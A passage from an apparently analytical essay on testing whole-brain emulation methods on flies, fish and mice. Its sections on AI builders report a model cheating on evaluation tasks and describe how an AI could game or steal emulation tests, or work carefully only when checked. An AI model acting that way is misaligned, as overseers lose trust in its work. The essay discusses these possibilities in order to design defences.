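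The network correctly identified only about a third of the cell types known to use serotonin, and it often misclassified Kenyon cells as dopamine neurons. In the map that Minnick and colleagues used, software also labelled the two APL cells as excitatory. In a living fly, these cells release GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter, and keep most Kenyon cells quiet. Their 22,926 synapses onto Kenyon cells were therefore all excitatory in the model instead of inhibitory. Correcting this helped, but too many Kenyon cells were still active.

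*Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* points out that a synapse's sign (whether it excites or inhibits) depends on the receiving cell's receptors as well as the transmitter. Glutamate, for example, usually excites neurons in a mammal's brain but inhibits them in the fly's antennal lobe. Some neurons may also release more than one transmitter. According to *Single-Cell Transcriptomic Reveals Dual and Multi-Transmitter Use in Neurons Across Metazoans*, 612 of 7,102 neurons from fly larvae had active marker genes for both GABA and glutamate. Active genes don't prove that a neuron releases both, but if some of these neurons do, a model that gives each neuron a single sign will get those neurons wrong.

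The basic distinction between excitatory and inhibitory synapses should be easier to make in people than in flies. Eckstein and colleagues note that in larger animals experts can often tell the two apart by the synapses' symmetry or the shape of their vesicles, the packets that hold the transmitter.

### Synapse strength and neuron types

Most fly models estimate a connection's strength from its number of synapses, but that number is uncertain. In the map that Minnick and colleagues used, software detected about 37 outgoing synapses per Kenyon cell, whereas an earlier brain map shows about 200.

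Errors in strength seem to do the most damage to weak pathways. Every tested pathway onto an identified neuron worked at some level of stimulation if it supplied at least 2 per cent of the target's input, but the seven that supplied 0.03 per cent or less did not. One of the seven runs from sugar-sensing neurons on the legs to the feeding neuron MN9. It supplies 0.02 per cent of MN9's input, and it also failed in Muñoz Arias's networks.

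Synapse size tracks strength in the cortex, so it might indicate the strength of a connection better than the number of synapses does, though not when synapses weaken without shrinking. No fly model described here uses synapse size. A tester could compare three versions of the same model, one using synapse number, one using size and one using strengths measured in living tissue.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, did something similar for several details at once. Their model of motion vision, which Eon later used for its fly's visual activity, has 45,669 neurons of 64 types. All neurons of one type share a resting voltage and a response speed, and all synapses from one type to another share a basic strength. The wiring map and these assumptions left 734 unknown numbers, whereas a model without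 a map would have had more than a million.

To set those numbers, the team trained the network to judge motion in film clips, without using any recordings of neural activity. They repeated the training 50 times and compared the ten best models with the results of 26 earlier studies. Together, the models correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to light or to dark. They also predicted which way an edge has to move to excite the T4 and T5 cells, the fly's motion detectors. The researchers then took information away:

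| What the model had | Prefers light or dark? | Detects direction of motion? | Which direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full map and training | Right | Right | Right |
| Full map, no training | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Connections and signs but no synapse counts, with training | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Connections only, with training | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

Each detail was necessary for some predictions and unnecessary for others, so whether synapse counts matter depends on what the emulation has to predict. When the team merged all excitatory neuron types into one and all inhibitory types into another, the predictions became as poor as those of the untrained model. A scan of this circuit therefore has to identify each neuron's type, but it may not have to record ion channels, because training could supply the properties of each type.

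### What a task and a few recordings can add

Training did not determine which direction of motion a type of motion detector called T4c preferred. In some of the 50 models it preferred upward motion, as it does in real flies, while in others it preferred downward motion or had no preference. The upward and downward groups had average task errors of 5.297 and 5.316, a difference of less than half a per cent. Knowing only that real T4c cells prefer upward motion was enough to pick out the right group, which also had the right properties for two types of neuron that feed into T4c.

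Training missing parameters on a task is much less useful for emulating a whole person. Researchers know roughly what the fly's motion circuit does, but nobody can specify the task of an entire human brain. Training also pushes a model towards good performance, so if a volunteer had a poor sense of direction, training the missing parameters on navigation might give the emulation a good one.

Recordings can supply the missing information without this drawback. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how many are needed. They used one artificial network, the teacher, in place of a brain. A second network, the student, had the same wiring but lacked information about the teacher's neurons, such as how readily each one responds. They adjusted the student until it matched the activity of some of the teacher's neurons,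 then checked whether it also predicted the rest. Some of the teachers used real wiring from two fly circuits, one that moves a larva's muscles and one that tracks an adult's heading.

In an earlier talk at the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024), Beiran reported that the wiring often did not determine the activity, even when student and teacher performed the same task. Given both the wiring and recordings from a small number of neurons, the student predicted the activity of the others well above chance, but it failed when given the recordings without the wiring.

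The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the network's activity (roughly, how many independent patterns it takes to describe that activity), not on the number of neurons. In the fly's heading circuit, the activity is mostly a single bump that moves around a ring, so a few recordings reveal a lot.

This is encouraging for large brains, where researchers can record only a small share of the neurons. But a whole mouse brain must have far more patterns than a heading circuit, and recordings from the upper cortex may miss those in the cerebellum. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory also indicates which neurons would be most informative to record. This could help surgeons decide where to place electrodes in a human volunteer before the scan.

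The student model started with the right kind of equations and lacked only some parameter values, an advantage that no builder of a brain emulation has. If an emulation omits a signal that the brain uses, tuning its parameters may make it match the recordings but still be wrong under conditions that weren't recorded.

### Neuromodulators and glia

Peptides are the best candidate for such a signal, since signalling outside synapses is one reason the worm's wiring predicts its activity so poorly. Flies have about 53 peptides and peptide hormones. An electron microscope shows the dense-core vesicles that carry them, but not which peptide is inside. Eckstein and colleagues' network labelled some neurons as using the modulator octopamine when they make an insulin-like peptide, apparently because both kinds of neuron are full of these vesicles. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete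 visual system* says there is still no robust method for detecting this kind of signalling.

A model without neuromodulators might match a calm, well-fed fly but not a starving one, so comparisons between the model and the animal must cover several internal states. Neuromodulator levels change within hours, so a scan could at best capture the levels just before death. Receptor locations last longer and are probably more important to record.

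The evidence on glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, is the weakest. Glia remove used transmitter from synapses and regulate the fluid around neurons, and Lappalainen and colleagues list them among the factors known to influence neural activity. None of the fly models described here simulates these functions. Minnick and colleagues' network contains 6,281 glial cells, but it treats them as ordinary neurons, and they hardly fire. The network works with these cells included, but that isn't evidence about real glia, which do little of their work by spiking.

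The larval zebrafish would be a good animal for a proper test. Researchers could disable some of the glia in a living fish, record the change across most of its brain, and see whether a model needs a glial component to predict that change.

### Molecular labels and brains preserved today

Expansion microscopy could supply many of the details that electron microscopy misses. A technician anchors the tissue's proteins to a gel, which swells in water and pulls them apart. Antibodies carrying fluorescent dyes then mark chosen proteins in different colours. Boyden and Körding show a worm enlarged threefold, with separate colours for a structural protein, a motor protein and a protein from the cell nucleus. Labels for receptors, ion channels and the proteins that form gap junctions would be more useful for building an emulation.

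Labels show where a protein is and roughly how much of it there is, but not how it affects a neuron's voltage. Boyden and Körding suggest calculating that effect from the proteins' structure, or measuring it by disturbing the proteins in living cells. Each extra label also adds staining and imaging time, which is substantial for a whole mouse brain. Comparing fly or fish models with and without each protein would help builders decide which labels to include.

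People who have their brains preserved today can leave the choice of scanning method for later, because a stored brain can be scanned when microscopes improve. But they depend on what the preservation keeps. If a molecule washes out or breaks down, no later scan can record it, although someone building the emulation might still infer it from the type of neuron.

Chemical fixation binds proteins in place, so many of them probably survive, but it holds ions and other small molecules much less well. Strong fixation can also change a protein so that antibodies no longer bind to it. In that case the information may still be there, but current labels cannot detect it.

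Laboratories could test which molecules survive preservation now, without emulating anything. They would preserve mice exactly as companies preserve people, including any delay after death, and store the brains. Then they would label a long list of receptors, channels and peptides, and compare the results with fresh tissue. Until someone does this, a company can't justify a cheaper preservation method by citing a fly model that works without the molecules the method loses.

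### From an animal's needs to a person's

A successful animal emulation would not justify leaving a detail out of a scan, because animal tests are better at showing that a detail is necessary than that it is dispensable. If the fly model reproducibly fails without gap junctions at the giant fibre, that is enough to show that it needs them. To show that it could do without some other detail, a tester would have to rule out a failure in every behaviour, internal state and length of time that matters. If a detail makes a difference in 2 per cent of situations, a tester who tries 30 situations at random has a 55 per cent chance (0.98³⁰) of never seeing it.

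Human brains also have features that the test animal lacks. In mammals, some glia wrap nerve fibres in myelin, a fatty coating that speeds up signals, and its thickness affects when a signal reaches a distant region. Flies have no myelin, so emulating a fly could not show whether a scan of a human brain must record it.

It also isn't certain that emulating a person requires every detail that emulating a fly does. The giant fibre is part of an escape reflex that people don't have, and a human brain may use gap junctions less. But, as with the worm, leaving out a necessary detail does more harm than including an unnecessary one, and here a volunteer's brain could be destroyed for an incomplete scan. Any detail that proved necessary in an animal should therefore stay on the list for humans unless good evidence from human tissue shows that it can be left out.

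### Whether larger brains tolerate more error

Supporters of simpler models can object that this caution would make the list far too long, because errors that would disable a worm may cancel out in a large brain. Artificial neural networks provide some support for this, since engineers can delete many of their connections or round off their numbers without losing much performance. People also lose neurons as they age and usually remain themselves.

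Even the fly provides some evidence for this. When Minnick and colleagues removed a random 20 per cent of the neurons, their virtual flies still reached 2.5 of 3 odour sources on average. But when they removed the 1 per cent with the most synapses, the flies reached none, mainly because their legs nearly stopped moving.

Errors mostly cancel out if they are independent. Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 inputs of similar size, and the model gets each one wrong by about 20 per cent, some too strong and some too weak. The total will be off by only about 0.2 per cent. But if the model makes every input 20 per cent too strong, so is the total, however many inputs there are.

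Bigger brains probably tolerate random tracing mistakes better than smaller ones do, but leaving out a type of receptor or misjudging a transmitter affects every synapse of that type in the same direction. A tenth of a milligram of LSD, which acts mainly on serotonin receptors, can transform a person's experience for hours while leaving the wiring almost untouched. A human emulation with slightly wrong serotonin receptors might be changed in a similar way. Serotonin is also the transmitter that Eckstein and colleagues' network was worst at recognising.

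Testers can use the animal emulations to measure how tolerance for errors changes with brain size. They would introduce the same errors into fly, fish and mouse emulations, once at random and once in every synapse of a single type, and record how large the errors must be before each emulation fails. If the mouse emulation tolerates much larger random errors than the fly emulation, builders could accept less proofreading for a human brain. They could accept less molecular detail only if the mouse emulation also tolerated larger errors in every synapse of a single type.

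## How builders can fit a fixed set of animal tests

When a fly emulation fails a test, its builder will usually change the model and test it again, keeping the change if the score goes up. The builder might add a type of synapse or adjust how quickly a neuron responds. After hundreds of rounds, a high score on the validation suite, the set of tests an emulation must pass, may only mean that the model fits those particular tests. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

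### A mediocre model with a near-perfect score

Suppose a suite has 40 independent tests and a builder has 1,000 candidate models, all equally mediocre. Each model has an 80 per cent chance of passing any one test, so on average it passes 32. The chance that a particular model passes at least 39 is

0.8^40 + 40 × 0.2 × 0.8^39 ≈ 0.00146,

or about 1 in 680. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is 1 − (1 − 0.00146)^1000, or about 77 per cent. The builder naturally submits that model, and it looks almost perfect. On 40 new tests it would again pass about 32, because it was never better than the others.

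The problem remains even if one of the candidates is excellent. A model with a 98 per cent chance of passing each test would pass at least 39 of the 40 about 81 per cent of the time. But on average between one and two of the mediocre models would also pass, so only about a third of the passing models would be excellent. A fresh set of 40 tests would separate them, because the excellent model would probably pass again and a mediocre one that had passed by luck almost certainly would not.

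Real candidates are rarely independent, because many are variants of one model and fail the same tests. A builder with 1,000 candidates therefore has fewer than 1,000 independent chances to pass by luck. Tests also overlap, which makes a lucky pass more likely. If the 40 tests fell into ten groups of four, and the tests in each group always gave the same result, a mediocre model would pass all 40 about one time in nine. A suite with separate tests for walking towards sugar, yeast, banana and vinegar might overlap almost this much.

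### Many settings, one behaviour

Brain models are especially prone to overfitting because very different models can behave alike. Prinz, Bucher and Marder showed in 2004 that many different network configurations can produce the same behaviour in a circuit, which neuroscientists call degeneracy. Han, Poggio and Cheung cite this result in *System Identification of Neural Systems* (2023).

Researchers often study how different parameter values can produce the same behaviour in the pyloric circuit, which drives rhythmic movements of a crustacean's stomach. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* uses a model of this circuit with seven chemical synapses and three cells that take turns firing in bursts. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a collection of simpler model circuits.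 Their neurons all started and stopped firing in the same order, but seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94 per cent of the range the researchers had allowed. A modeller who knew only that a circuit fired in the right order could not have worked out those seven values.

Doloc-Mihu and Calabrese (2012), in *Exploring the relationships between neuronal parameters and network activity*, varied eight parameters in a model of two neurons that help time a leech's heartbeat. They ran about 10.3 million versions of the pair and sorted them into ten groups by electrical activity, so at least one group must contain more than a million different settings. The groups are broad, though, and one consists of models that stay silent.

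Degeneracy is harmless if two settings behave alike in every situation, because the builder can use either. It causes trouble when the settings behave alike in the tested situations but differ in others, such as when the animal is hungry or drugged. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that recordings of undisturbed activity often cannot determine a model's parameters uniquely. A builder who tunes to such recordings may pick a wrong setting without being able to tell.

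### When the wrong model scores best

Han and colleagues tested whether the usual ways of comparing models with brains would identify the right model if it were among the candidates. They used artificial image-recognition networks, whose designs they knew, as stand-ins for a brain. They then compared how well six candidate designs predicted the responses of 3,000 units in each layer of a stand-in to 3,200 images. One candidate always had the same design as the stand-in, but had usually been trained from a different random start.

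The correct design usually scored highest, but not always. When a network called ResNet18 stood in for the brain, the best score for some layers went to CORnet-S, which has feedback connections that ResNet18 lacks. A neuroscientist who trusted the score would have concluded that the stand-in contained feedback loops.

These conditions were easier than those of any test on an animal, because the data contained no noise and the correct design was among the candidates. Another common measure of similarity ranked the correct design top, though sometimes narrowly. The designs were easier to tell apart with natural images than with textures and noise. But Han and colleagues also compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers, which work quite differently, and left out the stand-in's exact design. The two families' scores overlapped heavily in almost every layer.

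They also found that a network called AlexNet predicted recordings from monkeys' visual cortex about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. So a better prediction score can hardly show that a different network is more like the monkey.

Emulation builders start with a wiring map, which rules out many wrong designs. But the map leaves some questions open, and wrong answers to those could still score higher on prediction than the right ones.

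### ZAPBench

Two existing schemes try to guard against overfitting. ZAPBench, the zebrafish benchmark on which an AI search outperformed the competing models, is the more developed. For *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) recorded 71,721 neurons in a paralysed six-day-old larva. They projected moving patterns beneath the fish and detected swimming commands from the nerves in its tail, so that it could "swim" through a virtual world. The session covered nine conditions, including flashes of light, rotating patterns and darkness. A model receives either the last few seconds or the last few minutes of activity and must predict the next half-minute.

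For most conditions, modellers train on 70 per cent of the data, use 10 per cent to choose between models, and use the remaining 20 per cent only for the final score. Lueckmann and colleagues also kept one whole condition, in which the left and right halves of the fish's view turn light or dark, out of training. A model called TiDE did badly on this condition because it relied on information about the stimulus and had never trained on a stimulus like this one.

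The team also scored some deliberately simple forecasts, including one that just repeats each neuron's average response to the same stimulus. When models had only a few seconds of activity to work from, fewer than half of the runs (53 of 120) beat this forecast at predicting activity half a minute ahead. Without this comparison, a modeller could easily have believed they understood the fish when their model scored well only because the experiment was repetitive.

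ZAPBench would not work as an acceptance test for emulations, and its makers did not design it as one. They published all the recorded activity, including the part reserved for testing, so the safeguards against training on that part depend on modellers' honesty. All the data also come from one fish, because processing the electron microscope images of even one brain is expensive. Lueckmann and colleagues expect models trained on it to predict other fish less well. That might be appropriate for an emulation of this particular fish, but testers would need a second fish to find out whether the emulation method works more generally.

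### The Brain Emulation Challenge

The Carboncopies Foundation's newsletter *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) describes a scheme that avoids the shortage of animals by using artificial brains. Software grows neurons with realistic shapes, connects them, and trains the circuit to perform a function. It then runs virtual experiments on the circuit to produce simulated microscope images, electrode recordings and calcium imaging, with noise added. Contestants must build a working emulation from these data without being told the function.

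The organisers know everything about the original artificial brain, so they can score an entry on whether it performs the hidden function and on how closely its activity and structure match. They can also make a new brain for every round, which costs far less than scanning another fly. A builder who had overfitted to one artificial brain would then fail on the next.

A builder could still overfit to the software that makes the artificial brains. The Carboncopies Foundation's platform is open source, so a contestant could generate thousands of practice brains and learn patterns specific to the generator, such as its rules for training synapses. That knowledge would be useless for a real fly. The foundation says that success on artificial brains does not guarantee success on biological ones. The Challenge is better suited to exposing bad methods before anyone tries them on an animal. The foundation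 was still preparing to launch it in December 2025, and still described it as under development after Eon's fly announcement in March 2026.

### The case for standard tests

Linssen and Koene (2025), who both work with the foundation, argue in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that builders need standard tests to decide how much detail to include. For example, a simulation advances in small time steps, and halving the step typically doubles the computing. If the step is too long, neurons start to fire together when they shouldn't. A builder who measures synchrony can find the longest step that avoids this, instead of guessing.

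Linssen and Koene propose testing both the network's activity and the behaviour of the emulated individual. They want the tests to measure how closely the emulation matches the original rather than how well it performs, so the emulation of someone with dyslexia should have difficulty reading. By the same standard, the emulation of a mouse that was slow to learn a maze should also be slow. Builders then can't game the tests simply by training the model to be good at everything.

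A builder can tune an emulation to match a slow mouse's scores as well as a fast one's. Linssen and Koene expect companies to compete to offer the highest fidelity at the lowest cost. The easiest savings will be in whatever the standard tests don't measure. If the suite had no test for synchrony, a company could lengthen the simulation's time step, halve its computing bill and keep its score. Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive battery "necessary, but not sufficient".

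Standard tests are most useful during development, when builders need to compare methods and learn from failures. The decision to accept an emulation should rest on other tests.

### An AI builder

An AI builder could overfit in the same way as a human builder, but it could try many more models. A team of people might try a thousand, while an AI system might try a million, and then even worse models would pass. If each model has only a 70 per cent chance of passing each test, it will pass 28 of 40 on average, but about 12 in a million will pass at least 39.

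The builder may also know the tests in advance. Researchers publish proposed tests and most of the animal experiments that supply the correct answers, and AI systems train on such papers.

An emulation is a program that testers run on their own computers. A builder could cheat by including code that recognises the virtual maze and replays the right choice, or that searches the computer for the source animal's records.

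AI systems already do this kind of thing in other tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts as cheating any exploitation of bugs in the test environment and any strategy the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR also estimated the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success, but METR considers neither figure reliable. It also saw the model reason about the evaluation environment. The prompts and the wording of the tasks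 may have affected how often the model cheated. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions. None of the tasks involved brains, but a test of an emulation would also have hidden answers that could help a system pass.

Testers can block some of these attacks by restricting what the builder hands over. They could accept only a table of neurons, connections and parameters in a fixed format, then run it in their own simulator on a computer with no network connection. This would exclude a separate script, but a large network could still store learned answers in its connections. The restriction would also hamper an honest builder who discovered that, say, glia matter but couldn't include them in the format.

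### Secret tests and limited submissions

If the tests are secret, the builder can't tune an emulation to them directly, but outsiders can't check whether the tests are fair. Secret tests also become less useful with repeated use, because a builder who learns which ones an emulation failed can repair just those faults and submit it again.

Testers should therefore limit submissions and report only whether the emulation passed. With three submissions and no other feedback, a builder whose models are all mediocre has at most a 0.4 per cent chance of getting one through the 40 tests. Honest builders lose useful feedback under this rule, so they would need a public test suite for development.

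Neither safeguard works well against an AI builder that can predict which tests the examiners will choose. Suppose it correctly guesses 30 of the 40 secret tests and recreates them. If it tries about 800 mediocre models, each with an 80 per cent chance of passing any given test, it can expect to find one that passes all 30. That model still has an 80 per cent chance on each of the other ten, so it has a 38 per cent chance of passing at least 39 of the 40 on its first submission. Limiting submissions doesn't help, because the builder does this search before submitting anything.

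Examiners can keep builders from preparing for the specific tests they will face by choosing those tests at random. They might combine 20 stimuli, 5 internal states and 100 ways of damaging the brain into 10,000 possible tests, publish the whole list, and draw 40 at random after the builder has submitted the emulation. A model that would pass 80 per cent of the list has only a 1 in 680 chance of passing at least 39 of the 40, and one that would pass nearly the whole list is close to what the examiners want.

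For behaviour that all members of a species share, the examiners could also wait until after the draw to test living animals, so that builders would have no results to steal beforehand. They would need a laboratory that could run any test on the list at short notice. The method also can't detect faults that appear only in situations not on the list.

### New animals and altered scans

Testers could also ask the builder to hand over the whole method, not just a finished model. They would freeze the software and apply it to the brain of an animal not used in development. If an AI system makes decisions during each build, they would have to freeze it too and block its access to outside information.

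The new animal's turning bias and the smell it learned to avoid in a blind memory test are unpublished. Even an AI builder that predicts every question can get the answers only from the scan or by stealing the records, which the testers can keep offline. Testing with new animals is expensive, though, because each one needs its own brain map.

Altering an existing scan is a cheaper alternative. Testers could copy a fly map, delete the connections from the sugar-sensing neurons in the copy, and give the builder both versions without saying which is altered. The emulation built from the altered version should not respond to sugar. If it does, the builder has used knowledge of typical flies to fill in the missing connections.

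An honest builder might also restore the missing connections after mistaking their absence for a scanning error, so the testers should require a list of every repair. An AI builder with information about typical fly brains would probably detect a crude deletion. Subtler changes, such as swapping the strengths of a few connections, would be harder to detect but would also affect behaviour less. Altered scans are therefore a useful check on careless methods but a weaker one on a capable AI builder.

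### An unannounced species

Testers could go further and switch to another species once the method is frozen. An AI builder might guess a shortlist of species, but it would find few published experiments to copy for most of them, and preparing for them all would require a fairly general method.

A failure on an unfamiliar species is hard to interpret. Software trained on fruit flies to recognise neurotransmitters might misidentify those in an ant, yet still be reliable for fruit flies. A failure would therefore be only weak evidence against using the method on the species it was designed for, while a pass would be strong evidence that the method doesn't depend on details fitted to one animal.

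A close relative of the fruit fly with a different courtship song would be a fairer choice than an ant. Testers would still have to study its behaviour and map its brain, and hide both projects from the builder.

### Lesions and drugs

Zanichelli and colleagues want evaluations to include responses to controlled disturbances as well as predictions of normal activity. Lesions are particularly useful because so many are possible. If genetic tools let testers silence 1,000 types of neuron in a fly, they could choose from almost 500,000 pairs of types. No published dataset covers more than a small fraction of these pairs, so even an AI builder could not look up most of the answers.

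Many lesions have no visible effect, however, so a builder could score well by always predicting no change, as in the proboscis screen. Testers should therefore try the randomly chosen lesions on living flies and make sure enough of the lesions alter behaviour. This takes many flies and much laboratory time.

Compared with lesions, drugs are easier to give and they reach the whole brain, but there are fewer of them. The effects of common drugs, such as caffeine, are well known, so an AI builder could adjust the model to reproduce them. A new compound would make a better test if the testers knew which receptors it affects and had unpublished measurements of its effects on living animals. If emulated animals can suffer, repeated lesions and drug trials could harm them.

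### Inspecting internal activity

The Carboncopies Foundation argues that testers must examine the activity inside an emulation, because its outputs alone may not distinguish it from a table of stored responses, especially when a pre-trained body hides the emulation's mistakes. It wants the emulated neurons to fire in the same patterns and rhythms as a living fly's, both during a task and when the fly is idle. A simple script would fail this test because it has no neurons to compare.

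Testers can compare activity only where they have recordings of the animal. If an AI builder knows that recordings of mice come mainly from the upper cortex, it can match the activity there and neglect the rest of the brain. To prevent this, testers could record from electrodes at random places in the source mouse's brain before the scan. Each electrode would sample only a small region, but the builder would not know which regions it had to get right. The builder might find the electrode tracks in the scan, so the testers should also make tracks where they record nothing.

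Even matching activity wouldn't prove the mechanisms match, as Han and colleagues found with their artificial networks. Testers could learn more from the same electrodes by stimulating the living brain at random moments and comparing its responses with the emulation's.

### Careful with mice, careless with people

An AI builder could cheat in a way that defeats all of these tests. It can tell a mouse's brain from a person's, and can probably work out that people will check the mouse emulation thoroughly. It might therefore emulate mice carefully, passing every animal test honestly, but use a method that needs fewer resources on a person, whose emulation would be much harder to check.

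To reduce this risk, testers could require the builder to use the frozen method on people as well. The method would need some changes for a human brain, if only because of the brain's size. The builder should have to declare each change and, where possible, repeat the animal tests with that change.

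## What animals cannot show about human values and self-report

Testing an emulation method on mice leaves parts of a person untested, even if exactly the same method is later used on people, because mice have nothing like those parts. A mouse cannot explain its reasons or keep a promise against its own interest. Mice do seem to have moods and enjoy things, but they can't tell anyone when their moods or enjoyment have gone wrong.

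Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness and the preservation of personality out of their survey, which is reasonable for a technical document. But one reason they give for emulating brains is that AI systems built like the human brain might be easier to align with human values. That depends on an emulation keeping those values, and no milestone for worms, flies or mice measures whether it does.

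### Missing in animals, or present but unreported

| Feature of a person | Does a mouse have it? | Closest animal test |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | No | Its responses to other mice's calls |
| Autobiographical memory | At most in part | Whether it remembers where it found food |
| Moral commitments | No | How it treats its cage-mates |
| A wish to continue as an emulation | No | None |
| Mood | Probably | How readily it explores exposed places |
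| Enjoyment | Probably | How hard it works for sugar |
| Pain | Yes | Whether it guards an injury |

Someone who gave up meat for moral reasons may still like the taste. An emulation that kept the taste for meat but lost the moral reasons would go back to eating it, and a test of food preferences, which is all a mouse could take, would not detect the change. A mouse has even less that resembles a person's wish to continue. For an emulation to count as the same person, Sandberg and Bostrom require that the person about to be scanned could rationally care about its future as their own, a judgment a mouse cannot make.

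No improvement in animal testing will help with the first four features. Better tests can reveal more about mood, enjoyment and pain, but part of the experience will stay hidden. A mouse that guards its paw is probably in pain, but testers can't tell how much it minds.

### The analogy with drug testing

Drug developers also test on animals before people. Drug testing is only an analogy for brain emulation, but its long record lets researchers measure how well findings in animals carry over to people.

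Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*, used 122 reviews covering 367 treatments. Of the treatments first tested in animals at least ten years earlier, 50 per cent reached a human study, 40 per cent reached a randomised trial and 5 per cent were approved. None of the 16 treatments for mental health disorders was approved. This isn't strong evidence that psychiatry does worse, because all 16 would fail 44 per cent of the time even if each had a 5 per cent chance of approval. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a 2026 review of rodent research on acute injuries, reports 3 clear successes among 83 drugs with known outcomes, although 29 others were approved for a different condition.

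Approval rates are a harsh way to judge the animal studies. Sueur (2026), in *The 5% Problem*, argues for replacing animal experiments but accepts that treatments also fail for lack of money, manufacturing problems or badly designed trials. Ineichen and colleagues compared animal and human studies of 62 treatments more directly, using the share of studies with positive results. The share among human studies was 0.86 times the share among animal studies. For the seven mental health treatments the ratio was 0.60, though it could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.37 to 0.97. Only half of the randomised trials had positive results, compared with 79 per cent of the animal studies. Ineichen and colleagues suspect that weak designs inflated the results of both the animal studies and the early human studies.

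Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, worked in animals and in patients. But in patients it had a severe side effect that the animal studies missed, because it is caused by a virus that rodents don't have. Similarly, an emulation method that failed only in the brain's language areas would pass every mouse test, because mice lack those areas.

A drug can work in mice and fail in people because their bodies differ. An emulation method should carry over from animals to people more reliably, because it is supposed to measure whatever brain it is given. Differences between species matter mainly where the method relies on rules learned from animals. But a volunteer can't undo a scan, whereas doctors can start a drug at a low dose and stop if something goes wrong.

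### Rimonabant

The weight-loss drug rimonabant shows how hard it is to judge feelings from animal behaviour. It blocks the CB1 receptor, which responds to cannabis and similar substances that the brain makes. Cannabis makes people hungry, and blocking the receptor helped patients lose weight.

The European Union authorised rimonabant in June 2006, with a warning about depression. A year later, a committee advising the US regulator declined to recommend it, mainly because of the risk of depression and suicidality, according to *A possible role for the endocannabinoid system in the neurobiology of depression*. In October 2008, the European Medicines Agency concluded that the drug roughly doubled the risk of psychiatric disorders and recommended suspending it. The manufacturer's authorisation ended in January 2009, according to the agency's *Procedural steps taken and scientific information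 after the authorisation* (2009).

Researchers had already seen signs of trouble in animals. *Endocannabinoid System and Synaptic Plasticity*, a 2007 review, describes experiments with a raised, cross-shaped maze in which anxious animals avoid the two arms without walls. Rimonabant made rats more anxious in this maze. In one experiment, though, it made mice less anxious, and in another it had no effect on their first visit but reduced their anxiety on the second. Mice bred without the receptor that rimonabant blocks were more anxious than ordinary mice, but mainly under bright light or in unfamiliar surroundings. The drug also made rats and mice slower to learn that a frightening sound had become harmless.

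The results in rats gave reason to expect anxiety in patients, and *Translational evidence for the involvement of the endocannabinoid system* concludes that blocking the receptor has broadly similar effects in rodents and people. But the animals could not show how many patients would suffer or how badly.

Depression was harder to foresee. Researchers tried the drug against obesity because blocking the receptor makes rewards less rewarding. A rat that eats less may be less hungry, or it may have lost interest in things it used to enjoy, which in a person is a symptom of depression. Unlike a patient, the rat can't say which it is, so researchers looking for a weight-loss drug could easily take either for success.

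Even the human trials understated the problem. The European Medicines Agency concluded that serious psychiatric disorders might be more common than in the trials it had first assessed, and some trials had excluded people with a history of depression.

An emulation method could have a similar fault, dulling enjoyment or raising anxiety in some brains but not in others. According to *Modulation of Endocannabinoid System Components in Depression*, a US report found psychiatric symptoms in 26 per cent of people taking rimonabant and 14 per cent of those taking a placebo, so the drug apparently harmed about one person in eight. If a method harmed 12 per cent of the brains it copied and testers could emulate only two mice, there would be a 77 per cent chance that neither was harmed. Even if one was, the testers would still have to recognise the harm from its behaviour.

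### Testing the method instead of the person

Supporters of staging can reply that a mouse emulation is meant to test the method, not anyone's values. In Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, a mouse emulation proves that the method can handle a mammal's brain, and the main task is then to scale up techniques that already work.

Honesty presumably depends on synapses, receptors and learning rules, as a mouse's knowledge of a maze does, rather than on an organ of its own. If people and mice share that machinery, a method that copies it accurately will also copy a person's honesty, even though nobody knows which synapses are responsible. In that case, the method would not need to be tested on honesty first.

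This is the strongest defence of animal testing, and rimonabant partly supports it. The drug blocks a receptor that people and rats share, and it made both anxious. An emulation method that recorded the receptor wrongly might therefore cause problems in emulations of both, and careful testers could catch the error in rats. But sharing one receptor, or even the main rules for changing synapses, doesn't show that people and rodents share everything a person's values depend on.

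A validated method is also only likely, not certain, to work on a particular volunteer. Suppose it works on 19 mammal brains out of 20. It could still fail on the volunteer's brain, perhaps because the fixative reached part of it too late. Testers can check a mouse's emulation against their records of that mouse. To check a person's emulation, they would need records of that person, including what the person valued and how they acted on it. Doctors face a similar problem with approved drugs, so they still monitor each patient.

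### Errors that a mouse would not reveal

A photocopier that gets one letter in a thousand wrong can still produce a usable shopping list, but in a will the wrong letter might turn "now" into "not".

Suppose an emulation makes one extra bad choice in every 1,000. A trained mouse might already choose the wrong odour 10 per cent of the time, so its emulation would choose it about 10.1 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, testers would need about 700,000 trials with the living mouse, even if they could run the emulation as often as they liked. At 500 trials a day, this would take almost four years, which is longer than the two or three years a mouse lives. Now suppose a scrupulously honest person has 20 opportunities a day to tell a self-serving lie. An emulation of them with the same fault would tell one about every seven weeks. The fault would be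 much easier to notice in the person's emulation because the person hardly ever lied.

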